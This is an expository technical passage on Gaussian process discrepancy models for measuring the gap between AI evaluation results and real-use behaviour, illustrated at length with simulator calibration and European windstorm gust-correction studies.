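# Gaussian process discrepancy models for estimating how far AI evaluations and self-reports depart from behaviour

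## Simulators, discrepancy terms and Gaussian processes

Developers and outside testers evaluate an AI system by giving it prepared tasks and counting how often it does something of interest, such as solving the problem or breaking a rule. These evaluations are easy to run and plentiful. Behaviour in ordinary use is harder to measure, since someone has to obtain the records, find the relevant cases and judge them, so it has been measured for only a few kinds of task. The two measurements can also differ systematically. For example, an evaluation may understate how often a behaviour occurs on one kind of task, however many times it is run. A discrepancy model is a statistical method that estimates this gap from the few kinds of task where both measurements exist, and works out how far to trust the estimate for other kinds.

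The method comes from the statistics of computer simulation, where the same imbalance is common. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* explains that real experiments are expensive and cover few configurations, while simulations cost much less but introduce bias because they idealise reality. In *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, O'Hagan (2004) uses the word simulator for both a mathematical model and the program that implements it, and treats it as a function that takes inputs and returns a prediction of some real quantity. The term can also cover any cheap, imperfect source of such predictions, including an AI evaluation or a self-report, meaning a system's own answers about how it behaves. Paired data are cases with both a simulator output and a measurement of the real quantity.

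### The Kennedy and O'Hagan equation

Two statisticians at the University of Sheffield, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed the framework that most later work has followed. In its usual form the equation is

observation = simulator(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

or, in symbols, z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

The simulator takes two sorts of input, x and θ. *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (Vaidyanathan, 2014), a set of slides on the 2001 paper, illustrates them with a program that predicts the concentration of a drug in a patient's blood. Tablet size and how often the patient takes the tablets belong to x, because people can set or observe them in reality. The rates at which the drug moves between parts of the body belong to θ, the calibration parameters. The program needs values for these rates, but nobody knows the right ones, so the analyst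 has to infer them from blood samples.

The discrepancy δ(x) is the systematic difference that remains between reality and the simulator even at the best θ. It is a function of x, so it can be large for one input and negligible for another. A study of European windstorms, for example, split it into two parts, one for location and one for the size of the simulator's output. The noise ε is measurement error. Averaging many repeated measurements at the same x removes the noise but leaves the discrepancy unchanged. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, also separates the two, and adds that model error tends to have structure, whereas analysts usually idealise measurement error as Gaussian.

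The 2001 version also multiplied the simulator's output by an unknown constant, ρ. Sung and Tuo, in *A review on computer model calibration*, note that most later papers set ρ to 1. The discrepancy term then includes any proportional error, such as when a simulator understates every value by a fifth.

One of Kennedy and O'Hagan's examples is a 1993 accident at the Tomsk-7 chemical plant in Russia, which released radioactive material. There are 695 measurements of the ruthenium-106 that settled on the ground. The simulator was a quick formula for how a plume spreads downwind. Its x was position relative to the source and the plume's centre line, and its θ contained the logarithms of the amount released and the speed at which the material settled. By Vaidyanathan's account, the analysis used only 10 to 25 of the measurements to calibrate the formula and estimate its discrepancy, and then predicted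 the deposition at 670 other places.

When the simulator is fast, one chooses a trial value of θ, runs the simulator at every x that has a real measurement, and subtracts the outputs from the measurements. The differences are discrepancy plus noise. Given a probability model for δ, one calculates the likelihood of these differences and weights it by the prior, which is what one believed about θ before seeing the data. Repeating this over many trial values yields the posterior, the updated distribution over θ and δ together. Kennedy and O'Hagan replaced slow simulators with a statistical approximation, but the plume formula was fast enough to use directly.

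### What happens without the discrepancy term

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows the damage with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator is a straight line, βx, where β is the machine's efficiency at very low effort and has a true value of 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so its output is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x), which at x = 4 is one sixth below the ideal line 0.65x.

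Without δ, calibration fits a straight line through the origin. Only the slope can be adjusted, so it absorbs the effect of friction. With 11 measurements spread between x = 0.1 and x = 4, O'Hagan's estimate of β was 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 measurements, it was 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012. The error barely changed, but the true value went from three standard deviations away from the estimate to more than six. Unlimited data would give 0.565 with no uncertainty. A model without δ treats every departure from the line as independent noise, which averages out as measurements accumulate, but the effect of friction does not average out.

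The wrong estimate of β also depends on where one measures. Unlimited data between 0.1 and 2 would give 0.605, and unlimited data between 2 and 6 would give 0.529. According to Wilkinson and Lanyon's *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023), ignoring a simulator's faults commonly produces such incompatible estimates from different datasets, as well as estimates that are overconfident or physically implausible. *Introduction to discrepancy models*, Nuclear TALENT's course material for nuclear physicists, calls parameters estimated this way mere "fitting variables".

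When O'Hagan restored δ, the posterior for β became much wider and no longer narrowed around the wrong value. It still missed the true value of 0.65, because the data constrain the sum of simulator and discrepancy better than they constrain either one. Predictions did improve within the range of the measurements, where the corrected simulator tracked the real machine more closely as data accumulated.

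### A distribution over functions

To use the equation, we need a probability distribution for δ, which is an unknown function. A normal distribution describes one unknown number by its mean and variance. A joint normal distribution describes several unknown numbers and includes their correlations, so learning one of them shifts the estimates of the others. A Gaussian process extends this idea to a function. In the chapter *Regression* of the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) define it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which are jointly normal. Here the random variables are the values of δ at different inputs, so its values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution.

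The discrepancy δ is fixed but unknown. The friction loss at x = 3, for example, has a definite value, and the distribution expresses the analyst's uncertainty about it. O'Hagan's 2004 tutorial calls this epistemic uncertainty, and nearly all the uncertainty about a simulator's errors is of this kind.

The analyst has to specify a few things. The mean is the best guess at δ before any comparison with reality. It is usually zero, which amounts to having no prior reason to think the simulator too high or too low, though Kennedy and O'Hagan allowed a linear trend. The variance, σ², sets how far δ tends to stray from that mean. The kernel, r(x, x′), is the function that says how strongly the values at two points are correlated. (Many texts, Rasmussen and Williams's among them, fold the variance into the kernel.) A popular choice is the squared exponential,

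r(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance one has to move before the function can change much. At half a length scale the correlation is 0.88, at one it is 0.61, and at two it has fallen to 0.14.

The fit depends heavily on the length scale, ℓ. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a process with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fitted the data with the wrong length scales. At 0.3, the noise estimate fell to 0.00005, so the fitted function followed every wobble in the data, and its error bars widened quickly between points. At 3, the noise estimate rose to 0.89, and the same wobbles became random scatter around a nearly flat curve. Comparing the probability of the data under each setting clearly favoured the true values in that case. As a further check, O'Hagan's tutorial recommends predicting new points and seeing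 whether they fall within the stated bounds. A process that is too smooth will understate the uncertainty. Neither check is very informative with only a handful of paired cases.

### Learning from one measurement

Suppose the discrepancy has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the kernel gives its values at two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a correlation of 0.6. Subtracting the simulator's output from a real observation at x₁ gives a measured discrepancy d, with noise variance 0.25. What does d imply about the discrepancy at x₂?

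The measured value d contains both the true discrepancy at x₁ and the noise, so its variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Its covariance with the discrepancy at x₂ is 0.6, since the noise at x₁ has no connection with x₂. For jointly normal quantities the update is then

posterior mean = (0.6 / 1.25) × d = 0.48d

posterior variance = 1 − 0.6² / 1.25 = 0.712

Noise causes part of the shrinkage. Some of d is probably due to chance, so even at x₁ the estimate is 0.8d. The imperfect correlation causes the rest, reducing the factor from 0.8 to 0.48.

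As an invented example, let one unit be five percentage points. Suppose a system breaks a rule in 10% of coding tasks in an evaluation and 20% in records of real use, so d is ten points. For customer-service tasks, correlated at 0.6 with coding, the expected discrepancy is then 4.8 points, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. If the evaluation gives 12% for customer service, the corrected estimate is 16.8%. The correction is useful but weak, because measuring the coding discrepancy lowered the standard deviation only slightly from its initial five points.

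With several measurements the same calculation uses matrices. Let **d** be the list of measured discrepancies, K the table of covariances among the measured points, **k** the list of covariances between those points and the new one, and σₙ² the noise variance. Then

posterior mean = **k**ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹**d**

posterior variance = σ² − **k**ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹**k**

where I is the identity matrix. The observed values **d** appear in the first line and not in the second. So long as the kernel and the variances stay fixed, the error bars depend only on where people measured, and a shockingly large discrepancy leaves them as narrow as a trivial one would.

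The formula also shows why the location of the paired data matters. Repeated measurements at x₁ can remove the noise, but they cannot bring the variance at x₂ below 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. A single extra measurement on the far side of x₂, where the correlation with x₂ is also 0.6, reduces the variance to about 0.48 under the squared exponential kernel.

Move the new input further from the only measurement, and the influence of d dies away:

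| Distance from the measurement, in length scales | Correlation | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80d | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.71d | 0.38 |
| about 1 | 0.60 | 0.48d | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.11d | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01d | 1.00 |

Three length scales from the nearest data, the estimate has returned to the prior mean and the variance to its prior value. If the prior mean is zero, the "corrected" prediction is then the simulator's output, with error bars set by the chosen prior variance. O'Hagan's machine behaves similarly: adding more measurements between x = 0 and x = 4 did not improve the prediction at x = 6. An analyst with no paired data near some kind of task therefore gets the raw evaluation figure back.

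### Stationarity and exchangeability

The correlation of 0.6 in the worked example came from the squared exponential kernel, which depends only on the separation between two points. Rasmussen and Williams call a covariance function stationary if it depends only on x − x′, so that shifting both points together changes nothing. A stationary kernel for temperature gives two towns 20 kilometres apart the same correlation as any other pair separated by the same distance in the same direction, whether a plain or a mountain range lies between them. Stationarity is often a tolerable approximation and sometimes a bad one. Analysts who know that it fails can build that knowledge into the kernel. For example, the kernel in Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks* lets the variance of the discrepancy grow with x, because physicists trust the theory more at small x than at large x.

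Exchangeability concerns separate units, such as storms, model releases or tasks. Units are exchangeable if relabelling them would leave one's beliefs unchanged. For example, someone who buys a box of identical light bulbs has no reason to expect the third to fail before the seventh. If the first four burn out within a week, she will expect less of the fifth, because the bulbs share the unknown quality of their batch and each failure is evidence of it. She therefore does not treat the bulbs as independent, even though they are exchangeable. If she had seen two brands in the box, the labels would matter and inference from one bulb to the next would be less reliable.

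Under stationarity, a correlation estimated in one part of the input space holds for any other pair of points with the same separation. If units such as storms or model releases are also treated as exchangeable, the discrepancies measured for some of them can inform the estimate for one that has not been measured.

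## The windstorm study that modelled location error and intensity bias

Insurers estimate a storm's losses from its footprint, a map of the strongest gust at each place. Weather stations measure gusts directly, but they are scattered and their readings are imprecise. A weather simulator gives a value everywhere but can understate the strongest gusts. *Inference for spatial processes using imperfect data from measurements and numerical simulations* (Youngman and Stephenson, 2016) combines the two sources for 50 European windstorms. Its discrepancy term depends on both the location and the simulated gust speed.

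The storms date from 1979 to 2012 and come from a catalogue that Roberts, Champion and colleagues (2014) describe in *The XWS open access catalogue of extreme European windstorms*. Each footprint gives the highest three-second gust over 72 hours, ten metres above the ground, in grid cells about 25 kilometres wide. The simulator was the Met Office's Unified Model, which took its starting conditions from a reconstruction of past weather.

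Roberts and colleagues compared the footprints with station records and found a typical error of 5.7 metres per second (m/s) at stations below 500 metres. In some storms the simulated gusts levelled off once the measured ones passed about 25 m/s, roughly where damage begins. The size of this error varied even between similar storms. Jeanette (2002) and Kyrill (2007) crossed similar areas and produced very similar station readings, yet the simulator understated Kyrill's strong gusts much more. Kyrill had strong convection along its cold front, which the simulator's gust formula leaves out. For Anatol (1999), the simulator underestimated the pressure gradients. Roberts and colleagues concluded that applying one correction to every storm would make no sense.

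Youngman and Stephenson's main example is the windstorm Daria, which peaked on 25 January 1990 and cost insurers about $8.2 billion at 2012 prices. Its simulated gusts level off near 30 m/s, while the measured gusts keep rising.

### Predicting the true gust from the simulated one

At location s, let X(s) be the simulated gust, Z(s) the true gust and Y(s) the measured gust. The model is

Y(s) = Z(s) + noise

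Z(s) = m(X(s)) + spatial discrepancy(s) + intensity discrepancy(X(s))

The function m is a simple curve that turns the simulated speed into a first estimate of the true speed. The spatial discrepancy is a structure discrepancy, meaning an error that depends on position in the input space. For example, simulated speeds might be too low throughout central England. The intensity discrepancy, or intensity bias, depends on the simulator's output. For example, simulated speeds might be accurate at 20 m/s but much too low at 30 m/s.

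Unlike Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation, this model has no calibration parameters, because Youngman and Stephenson took existing simulations as given. Their symbol θ refers to the parameters of the kernels. Sun, Gramacy and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesizing simulation and field data of solar irradiance*, made the same simplification when they corrected weather models' estimates of sunlight at 1,535 American stations. With no calibration parameters to estimate, the analyst avoids the difficulty that O'Hagan met with his imaginary machine.

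The second equation also has a direction. It gives the distribution of the truth once the simulator's output is known, as in a regression of true gusts on simulated ones. Xiong, Youngman and Economou, in *Data fusion with Gaussian processes for estimation of environmental hazard events*, reverse it:

X(s) = a(s) + b × Z(s) + discrepancy(s)

In this model, the simulator's output is a distorted version of the truth. This makes it easier to treat each grid value as an average over a cell, but it leaves two unknown functions to estimate, the true field and the discrepancy. Xiong and colleagues warn that the data may not be enough to separate them when simulated values greatly outnumber measurements. They address this by assuming that the true field is smoother than the discrepancy, although their simulations gave similar results without this assumption.

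Youngman and Stephenson model the true gust as a function of the simulated one plus something extra, so they need no separate model of the true field. They justify this direction by noting that a coarse simulator smooths over small-scale detail. The approach requires a simulated value at every place where one wants a prediction.

### The fitted model

Youngman and Stephenson used only the pairs in which the simulated gust exceeded 15 m/s. They wanted the fit to concentrate on high speeds because gusts below 25 m/s very rarely cause losses. Also, some stations recorded a gust only if it exceeded a certain value, so the low readings are an unrepresentative sample.

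The mean is a quadratic,

m(x) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

with a prior centred on β₀ = 0, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0. At those values m(x) = x, so the starting assumption is that the simulator is right. The prior is tightest on β₀, which pulls the estimate back towards the simulated value at low speeds, where the simulator is more accurate anyway.

For the spatial kernel, Youngman and Stephenson first rotated the map's axes by an angle ω, because the prevailing winds in these storms are roughly south-westerly and errors may stretch further in one direction than the other. Along each rotated axis they used a Matérn kernel, a standard choice in geostatistics. For two points a distance h apart on that axis, the correlation is

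[1 / (Γ(ν) 2^(ν−1))] × (√(2ν) h/φ)^ν × K_ν(√(2ν) h/φ)

where Γ is the gamma function and K_ν is a modified Bessel function of the second kind. The range φ acts as a length scale, and ν controls smoothness. At ν = 1/2 the formula reduces to exp(−h/φ), which describes a jagged function. As ν grows it approaches the squared exponential kernel, whose functions are very smooth. Multiplying the values for the two axes gives the spatial correlation.

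The kernel for simulated speed is Gaussian, which is another name for the squared exponential:

exp(−((X(s) − X(s′)) / φ_X)²)

Two stations whose simulated gusts differ by φ_X therefore have an intensity correlation of 0.37. Youngman and Stephenson chose this form because they expected the bias to change very smoothly with speed.

The last part of the model is a nugget, extra variation at each station that is uncorrelated with variation at any other station. It contains measurement error and real variation in gusts that is too fine for a 25-kilometre grid. Both look like independent scatter, so the data determine only their total, which had a standard deviation of about 3.5 m/s. That total is an upper limit on the measurement error, whose standard deviation Youngman and Stephenson set at 3 m/s by judgement. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 1.8 m/s for the fine-scale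 variation. The larger the assumed measurement error, the more of an unusually high reading one attributes to the instrument.

| Part of the model | Form | How they set it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Quadratic in simulated speed | Three coefficients for each storm |
| Size of the discrepancy | One variance | Estimated for each storm |
| Correlation | Rotation, two ranges, two smoothness values, φ_X and the nugget | Seven parameters, shared by all 50 storms |
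| Measurement error | Standard deviation of 3 m/s | Chosen by judgement |

### What one storm contributes to another

Youngman and Stephenson set the covariance between different storms to zero and fixed the prior for the mean coefficients instead of learning it from the storms. Data from one storm can therefore affect the estimate for another only through the seven shared correlation parameters. Finding that the simulator is 8 m/s too low across Daria would not change the estimate for Kyrill. For a storm with no station readings, the model's best estimate is the simulated footprint.

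Sharing the correlation parameters kept their estimates stable, and separate variances and curves allowed for the differences that Roberts and colleagues had found. But the model cannot predict the bias of a storm that nobody has measured, and a similar model would be unable to predict the bias for an AI model before release.

The earlier correction in Roberts and colleagues' catalogue could in principle handle a storm with no gust measurements. They regressed the logarithm of the measured gust on the logarithm of the simulated gust, drawing each storm's coefficients from a common distribution. An analyst can average over that distribution to correct an unmeasured storm, though Roberts and colleagues did not. However, their regression treated the remaining errors at neighbouring stations as independent.

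Walsh, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model Framework to Quantify Uncertainty of Tropical Cyclone Precipitation*, combined the two ideas for rainfall forecasts. They modelled the forecast errors of 47 tropical cyclones as Gaussian processes. Each cyclone had its own variance and range, drawn from a common distribution, and all the cyclones shared a map of the average error at each place. The model treats the cyclones as exchangeable, if necessary after allowing for the coast where they made landfall. This let them put error bars on the forecast for a new storm before any rain had fallen. For six storms from 2018 and 2019, the observed rainfall fell within the error bars about as often as it should.

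### Estimating a gust between stations

For a single storm, let **y** be the list of measurements and **h**(x) the list (1, x, x²). Let H be the table with one such row for each station. The list **t**(s) contains the correlations between location s and the stations, and Σ is the table of correlations among the stations themselves. Adding the nugget gives A = Σ + λ²I, where λ² is the nugget's variance relative to the discrepancy variance σ². The standard predictor, which geostatisticians call kriging, applies the usual Gaussian process update to the amounts by which stations read above or below the storm's quadratic curve:

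estimate at s = **h**(X(s))ᵀβ̂ + **t**(s)ᵀA⁻¹(**y** − Hβ̂)

The variance of the smooth part of the discrepancy is

σ²[1 − **t**(s)ᵀA⁻¹**t**(s)]

Far from any station, only the curve is left.

In the 2016 paper, this predictor has a minus sign before the second term and 1/σ_Y² (the inverse of the measurement-error variance) in place of A⁻¹. This is almost certainly a misprint, because with a minus sign, a station that read above the curve would lower the estimates around it. The printed variance also has Σ⁻¹ where A⁻¹ belongs, which would be right only if every reading were exact. Youngman and Stephenson print the predictor with the plus sign and the full inverse matrix in their 2019 revision, *Spatial inference for hazard event intensities using imperfect observation and simulation data*.

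The windstorm study's formula for the variance omits a term for uncertainty about the mean coefficients, which Bastos and O'Hagan (2009) include in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*. Omitting it does little harm when a storm has hundreds of stations, but the term could be large with only ten paired cases.

### A sum in the text and a product in the fit

The equation for Z(s) adds a spatial discrepancy to an intensity discrepancy. If the two are independent Gaussian processes, their covariances also add. But Youngman and Stephenson fitted a covariance that multiplies the two kernels.

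Take two distant stations with a spatial correlation of 0.1, and suppose the simulator gives the same speed at both, so that their intensity correlation is 1. Under the product, their discrepancies have a correlation of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Under a sum with equal weights, it is (0.1 + 1) / 2 = 0.55. Other pairs show the same pattern:

| Pair of stations | Spatial correlation | Intensity correlation | Product | Equal-weight sum |
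|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, same simulated speed | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Far apart, same simulated speed | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Close, very different speeds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Far apart, very different speeds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Under the product, a reading at one station is informative about another only if the stations are close together and have similar simulated speeds, whereas under the sum either condition is enough.

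The difference grows with more data. Suppose ten stations are so far apart that their spatial correlations are practically zero. The simulator gives 30 m/s at all of them, and each reads 6 m/s above the storm's quadratic curve. An eleventh distant station has the same simulated speed. Under the equal-weight sum, any two of these stations have a correlation of 0.5. Ignoring measurement noise, the expected excess at the eleventh is then 10 × 0.5 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 0.91 of the average excess, or about 5.5 m/s, compared with zero under the product.

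The sum therefore suits an error that recurs all over the map whenever the simulator gives a certain speed. It also lets the analyst estimate a map of location errors and a curve of intensity bias separately. The product suits an error confined to one region and one range of speeds, such as when the simulator understates strong gusts on a particular coast but gets moderate gusts there right. It describes a single function of location and speed, which does not divide into a map and a curve.

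In the fitted windstorm model, the quadratic mean must therefore provide most of any correction for intensity bias across a whole storm. The Gaussian kernel on simulated speed only limits how far errors spread between neighbouring stations. This effect may be small, because neighbours on a coarse grid usually have similar simulated speeds.

Youngman and Stephenson present the product as a consequence of the division into spatial and intensity parts. But the general covariance in their appendix multiplies some kernels and adds others, so they could have used a sum. Their 2019 revision again suggests a product, and they write that its intensity factor would "essentially govern the overall bias" in the simulated speeds. The arithmetic above does not support that claim for stations far apart.

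A sum would make it hard to separate the quadratic mean from an additive intensity term, because both describe error as a function of simulated speed. The model fitted in 2019 avoids this problem by dropping the intensity process. Its mean consists of flexible curves in simulated speed, elevation and terrain unevenness, and a single Gaussian process models the spatial errors. The model is still in effect a sum, with the intensity bias included in the mean.

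### How much the correction helped

For Daria, correcting the simulated footprint reduced the root mean squared error against the station readings from 7.69 to 4.80 m/s, or by 38%. Over all 50 storms, the error fell from 5.39 to 3.62 m/s, or by 33%.

These figures appear to include the stations used to fit the model. Youngman and Stephenson give no separate error for the stations they held out, and their plot for Daria shows both groups together. The estimate at a fitted station already uses the reading it is tested against, so the error there will usually be smaller than at a new place. The figures are good evidence that the corrected maps agree with the readings, but they probably overstate the accuracy between stations. The readings also contain errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 3 m/s, even a perfect map of the true gusts would differ from the readings by about that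 much.

The 2019 revision has a cleaner test, because for most storms Youngman and Stephenson held out 50 stations and scored the corrected footprint only on those. The error fell by about 35% on average. The correction therefore also helps at places outside the fit, at least in the later model, which has no intensity process.

Youngman and Stephenson also tested the method with values known across the whole map, by treating a finer simulation, with cells of about 4 kilometres, as the truth. They tried to recover it from the 25-kilometre footprint and the finer simulation's values at the station locations. For Kyrill, the error over the whole map fell by 14%, from 3.15 to 2.70 m/s. The error fell for all 47 storms, by 24% on average. It was largest near the edge of the map, where stations were scarce, and the two suggest relying on the method only near stations.

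A separate question is how much the simulator contributes, since one could also interpolate between stations and ignore it. The 2016 comparison is only with the uncorrected simulator. Sun and colleagues tried both on their sunlight data by leaving out each of the 1,535 stations in turn:

| Prediction at the omitted station | Average error |
|---|---|
| Weather model, uncorrected | 32.80 |
| Station data alone, one Gaussian process for the whole country | 34.88 |
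| Weather model plus discrepancy, one process for the whole country | 24.07 |
| Station data alone, locally fitted processes | 24.73 |
| Weather model plus discrepancy, locally fitted processes | 23.68 |

With one process for the whole country, combining station data with the weather model was far better than using either alone. With locally fitted processes, which allow correlations to differ between regions, adding the weather model to the station data lowered the error by only about 4%. There were so many stations that most omitted ones probably had informative neighbours. A simulator should help more where measurements are sparse, but the discrepancy is also harder to check there.

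The comparison was more favourable in Xiong and colleagues' synthetic storms, where adding simulator output to 200 measurements produced lower errors and narrower intervals than using the measurements alone, and the intervals still contained the truth about as often. For a real storm, Imogen, they fitted their model to 100 French stations and held out 28. The 95% intervals contained 27 of the 28 held-out readings and missed an extreme gust, which the model underestimated. Extreme gusts matter most to an insurer, so good overall coverage is only partly reassuring.

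### Checking the assumptions

An analyst also needs to know whether the model's error bars are right. Youngman and Stephenson first drew semivariograms, which plot half the average squared difference between the residuals at two stations against the distance between the stations. If nearby errors are similar, the curve starts low and rises with distance. They drew one for each rotated map direction and one for simulated speed, and the fitted model matched the data well within the 95% bounds.

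Each plot groups pairs of stations by only one variable, so the plot for simulated speed mixes near pairs with distant ones, which makes it a weak test of the product against the sum. A more direct test would be to check whether residuals are correlated for distant pairs with almost equal simulated speeds.

For the remaining checks, Youngman and Stephenson withheld 30 pairs of measured and simulated gusts for Daria, predicted the measurements, and applied diagnostics from Bastos and O'Hagan. The simplest is the standardised residual, which is the measurement minus the prediction, divided by the predicted standard deviation. Bastos and O'Hagan treat values beyond about 2 in either direction as signs of conflict between prediction and measurement, though with 30 stations one or two are expected by chance. Several large residuals of the same sign in one part of the map would suggest that the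 mean is wrong or that the stationarity assumption fails.

Standardised residuals can all look acceptable while the correlations are wrong. Suppose that the model gives two neighbouring stations a correlation of 0.9, and their standardised residuals are +1.5 and −1.5. Neither is alarming alone, but the model implies that the two should err together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

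D = (**y** − **m**)ᵀV⁻¹(**y** − **m**)

where **y** now contains the held-out measurements, **m** their predictions and V the predicted covariance matrix. If the model is right, D should be close to the number of measurements, which is 2 here. Residuals of +1.5 and +1.5 give 2.4, but +1.5 and −1.5 give 45. A related check converts the residuals into uncorrelated ones, known as pivoted Cholesky errors, and orders them in a way that helps to show whether the variance or the correlation length is at fault.

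The model passed all of these checks for Daria, and Youngman and Stephenson report similar results for the other 49 storms. Its uncertainty is therefore about right at places like the held-out stations. This doesn't show that its estimates are accurate, since an imprecise model would also pass if its intervals were wide enough to reflect its errors. Bastos and O'Hagan also advise choosing test points that cover the whole region where the model will be used, because a model can pass in one part and fail in another. The thirty test stations come from the existing network, so they are little help in judging the estimates for places where the network has no stations.

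### Limits of the windstorm model

Youngman and Stephenson consider the Gaussian assumptions perhaps the biggest constraint. Gusts may depart from the prediction more often, or more lopsidedly, than a normal distribution allows. They suggest transforming the data first, for example with a Box-Cox power transformation. In the 2019 revision they add that a transformation would make the measurement error harder to interpret, because its size might no longer be constant.

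They also consider the shared correlation function a compromise that analysts with more measurements per storm might be able to drop. Their kernel depends on the distance and direction between two points, but not on whether land or sea lies between them. Drag slows a storm over land, and the storm may speed up again over sea, so they propose measuring distances over land and sea separately. Distance to the coast could also be included in the mean.

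The 2016 model also omits elevation. Roberts and colleagues had found that the simulator gives unrealistically slow winds at stations above about 500 metres, and had included elevation in their regression. Without elevation, the Gaussian process can apply a large error from a mountain station to a nearby valley with the same simulated wind speed. The 2019 model includes elevation.

The model also assumes that the stations are right on average. If instruments read too low in strong winds, the data alone would not be enough to tell that fault from intensity bias in the simulator, and the corrected footprint would be too low as well. Youngman and Stephenson lacked sufficient evidence of such a fault, and they note that allowing for one would require prior information about the instruments.

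Finally, the simulator may put the strongest winds in slightly the wrong place. The model compares measured and simulated gusts at the same location, so a displaced storm appears as simulated gusts that are too low on one side of the true track and too high on the other. The discrepancy can correct for this pattern where there are enough stations, but it cannot move the simulated storm to the right place. In the 2019 revision, Youngman and Stephenson suggest more general transformations that stretch or shift the map.

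## What theory and simulation experiments say can be learned

The windstorm model has no calibration parameters, so Youngman and Stephenson did not have to separate θ from the discrepancy δ. Most users of Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation do have to separate them, but the two are confounded, meaning that many different pairs of θ and δ fit the same measurements equally well. According to *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018), critics raised this problem as early as the published discussion of Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2001 paper.

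### Why any value of θ can fit

Suppose that unlimited measurements have revealed the real function r(x) exactly over some range. Pick any θ and set

δ(x) = r(x) − η(x, θ)

The simulator plus the discrepancy now equals reality at every x in the range, for any choice of θ. More measurements cannot help determine θ, because the argument already assumes an unlimited number.

O'Hagan makes this argument with his imaginary machine, which he and Jenný Brynjarsdóttir study at length in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014). The simulator is the line βx, and friction keeps the machine's real output below the line for the true efficiency, 0.65. Each value of β requires its own discrepancy:

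| Effort x | Real output | δ if β = 0.50 | δ if β = 0.57 | δ if β = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | +0.119 | +0.049 | −0.031 |
| 2 | 1.182 | +0.182 | +0.042 | −0.118 |
| 3 | 1.696 | +0.196 | −0.014 | −0.254 |
| 4 | 2.167 | +0.167 | −0.113 | −0.433 |

All three columns reproduce the real output exactly, so only the priors can favour one over another. A zero-mean Gaussian process makes small discrepancies more probable than large ones, so it favours 0.57 over the true value of 0.65, which needs a discrepancy that is negative everywhere and grows in magnitude.

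*Scaled Gaussian Stochastic Process for Computer Model Calibration and Prediction* (Gu and Wang, 2017) uses a simulation to show that the smoother the discrepancy, the less each extra measurement helps to estimate a simulator's parameter. The simulator is a single constant, θ, whose true value is 0. Gu and Wang drew 200 observations between x = 0 and x = 1 from a zero-mean Gaussian process with variance 1, then compared the log-likelihoods of θ = 0 and θ = 1. If the observations were independent, the expected gap would be half their number, or 100. The average gap was 3.50 with a correlation range of 0.1, equivalent to seven independent observations, and 0.93 with a range of 1, equivalent to slightly fewer than two.

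### The simple machine with a vague and an informed prior

*Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps* (2025) repeats O'Hagan's calibration without a discrepancy term and also finds that the estimate of β converges to a wrong value. Adding a discrepancy term δ with a vague prior (a zero-mean Gaussian process with no further knowledge about friction) did not recover the true value of 0.65 either.

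Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, worked out where such an estimate ends up if the measurements have no noise and the analyst fixes the kernel in advance. As Overstall and McGree (2022) explain in *General Bayesian L^2 calibration of mathematical models*, the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the θ whose discrepancy has the smallest norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This norm measures a function's size and also penalises its steepness, by an amount that depends on the kernel. For the exponential kernel exp(−|x − x′| / ℓ) on the range from 0 to 4, its square is

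‖δ‖² = ½[δ(0)² + δ(4)²] + ½ ∫ [δ(x)² / ℓ + ℓ δ′(x)²] dx

where δ′ is the slope of δ. Substituting the machine's discrepancy and minimising over β gives 0.554 at a length scale of 1 and 0.545 at a length scale of 4. As ℓ shrinks towards zero, the answer approaches 0.566. Two analysts with the same unlimited data and different length scales would therefore settle on different efficiencies, both wrong.

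The same formula explains why the posterior stays wide. With a flat prior on β and a length scale of 1, the posterior standard deviation cannot fall below 0.22σ, however many measurements there are. If σ is 0.2, about the typical size of the true friction loss over this range, the limit is 0.044. The true efficiency is then just over two standard deviations above the estimate.

O'Hagan's informed prior adds four conditions:

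δ(0) = 0, δ′(0) = 0, δ′(0.5) < 0, δ′(1.5) < 0

These conditions express the knowledge that friction causes no loss as effort approaches zero and that the loss is growing at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. The second condition, that the discrepancy has zero slope at zero, does the most to identify the efficiency. For any chosen β, that slope is 0.65 − β, so only the true efficiency makes it zero. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022), which reworks the example with 31 observations, finds that calibration with the informed prior does well, but warns that such strong conditions on derivatives are hard to obtain. The measurements could hardly have supplied them, since friction lowers the machine's output by only 0.008 at x = 0.5.

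*Physical Parameter Calibration* also considers a weaker condition, that the discrepancy averages zero over some range. This gives an efficiency of 0.574 when the range is 0.2 to 4 and 0.628 when it is 0.2 to 1. The shorter range does better because the simulator is nearly right at low effort, but an analyst would have to know that beforehand.

### Predicting inside and outside the measured range

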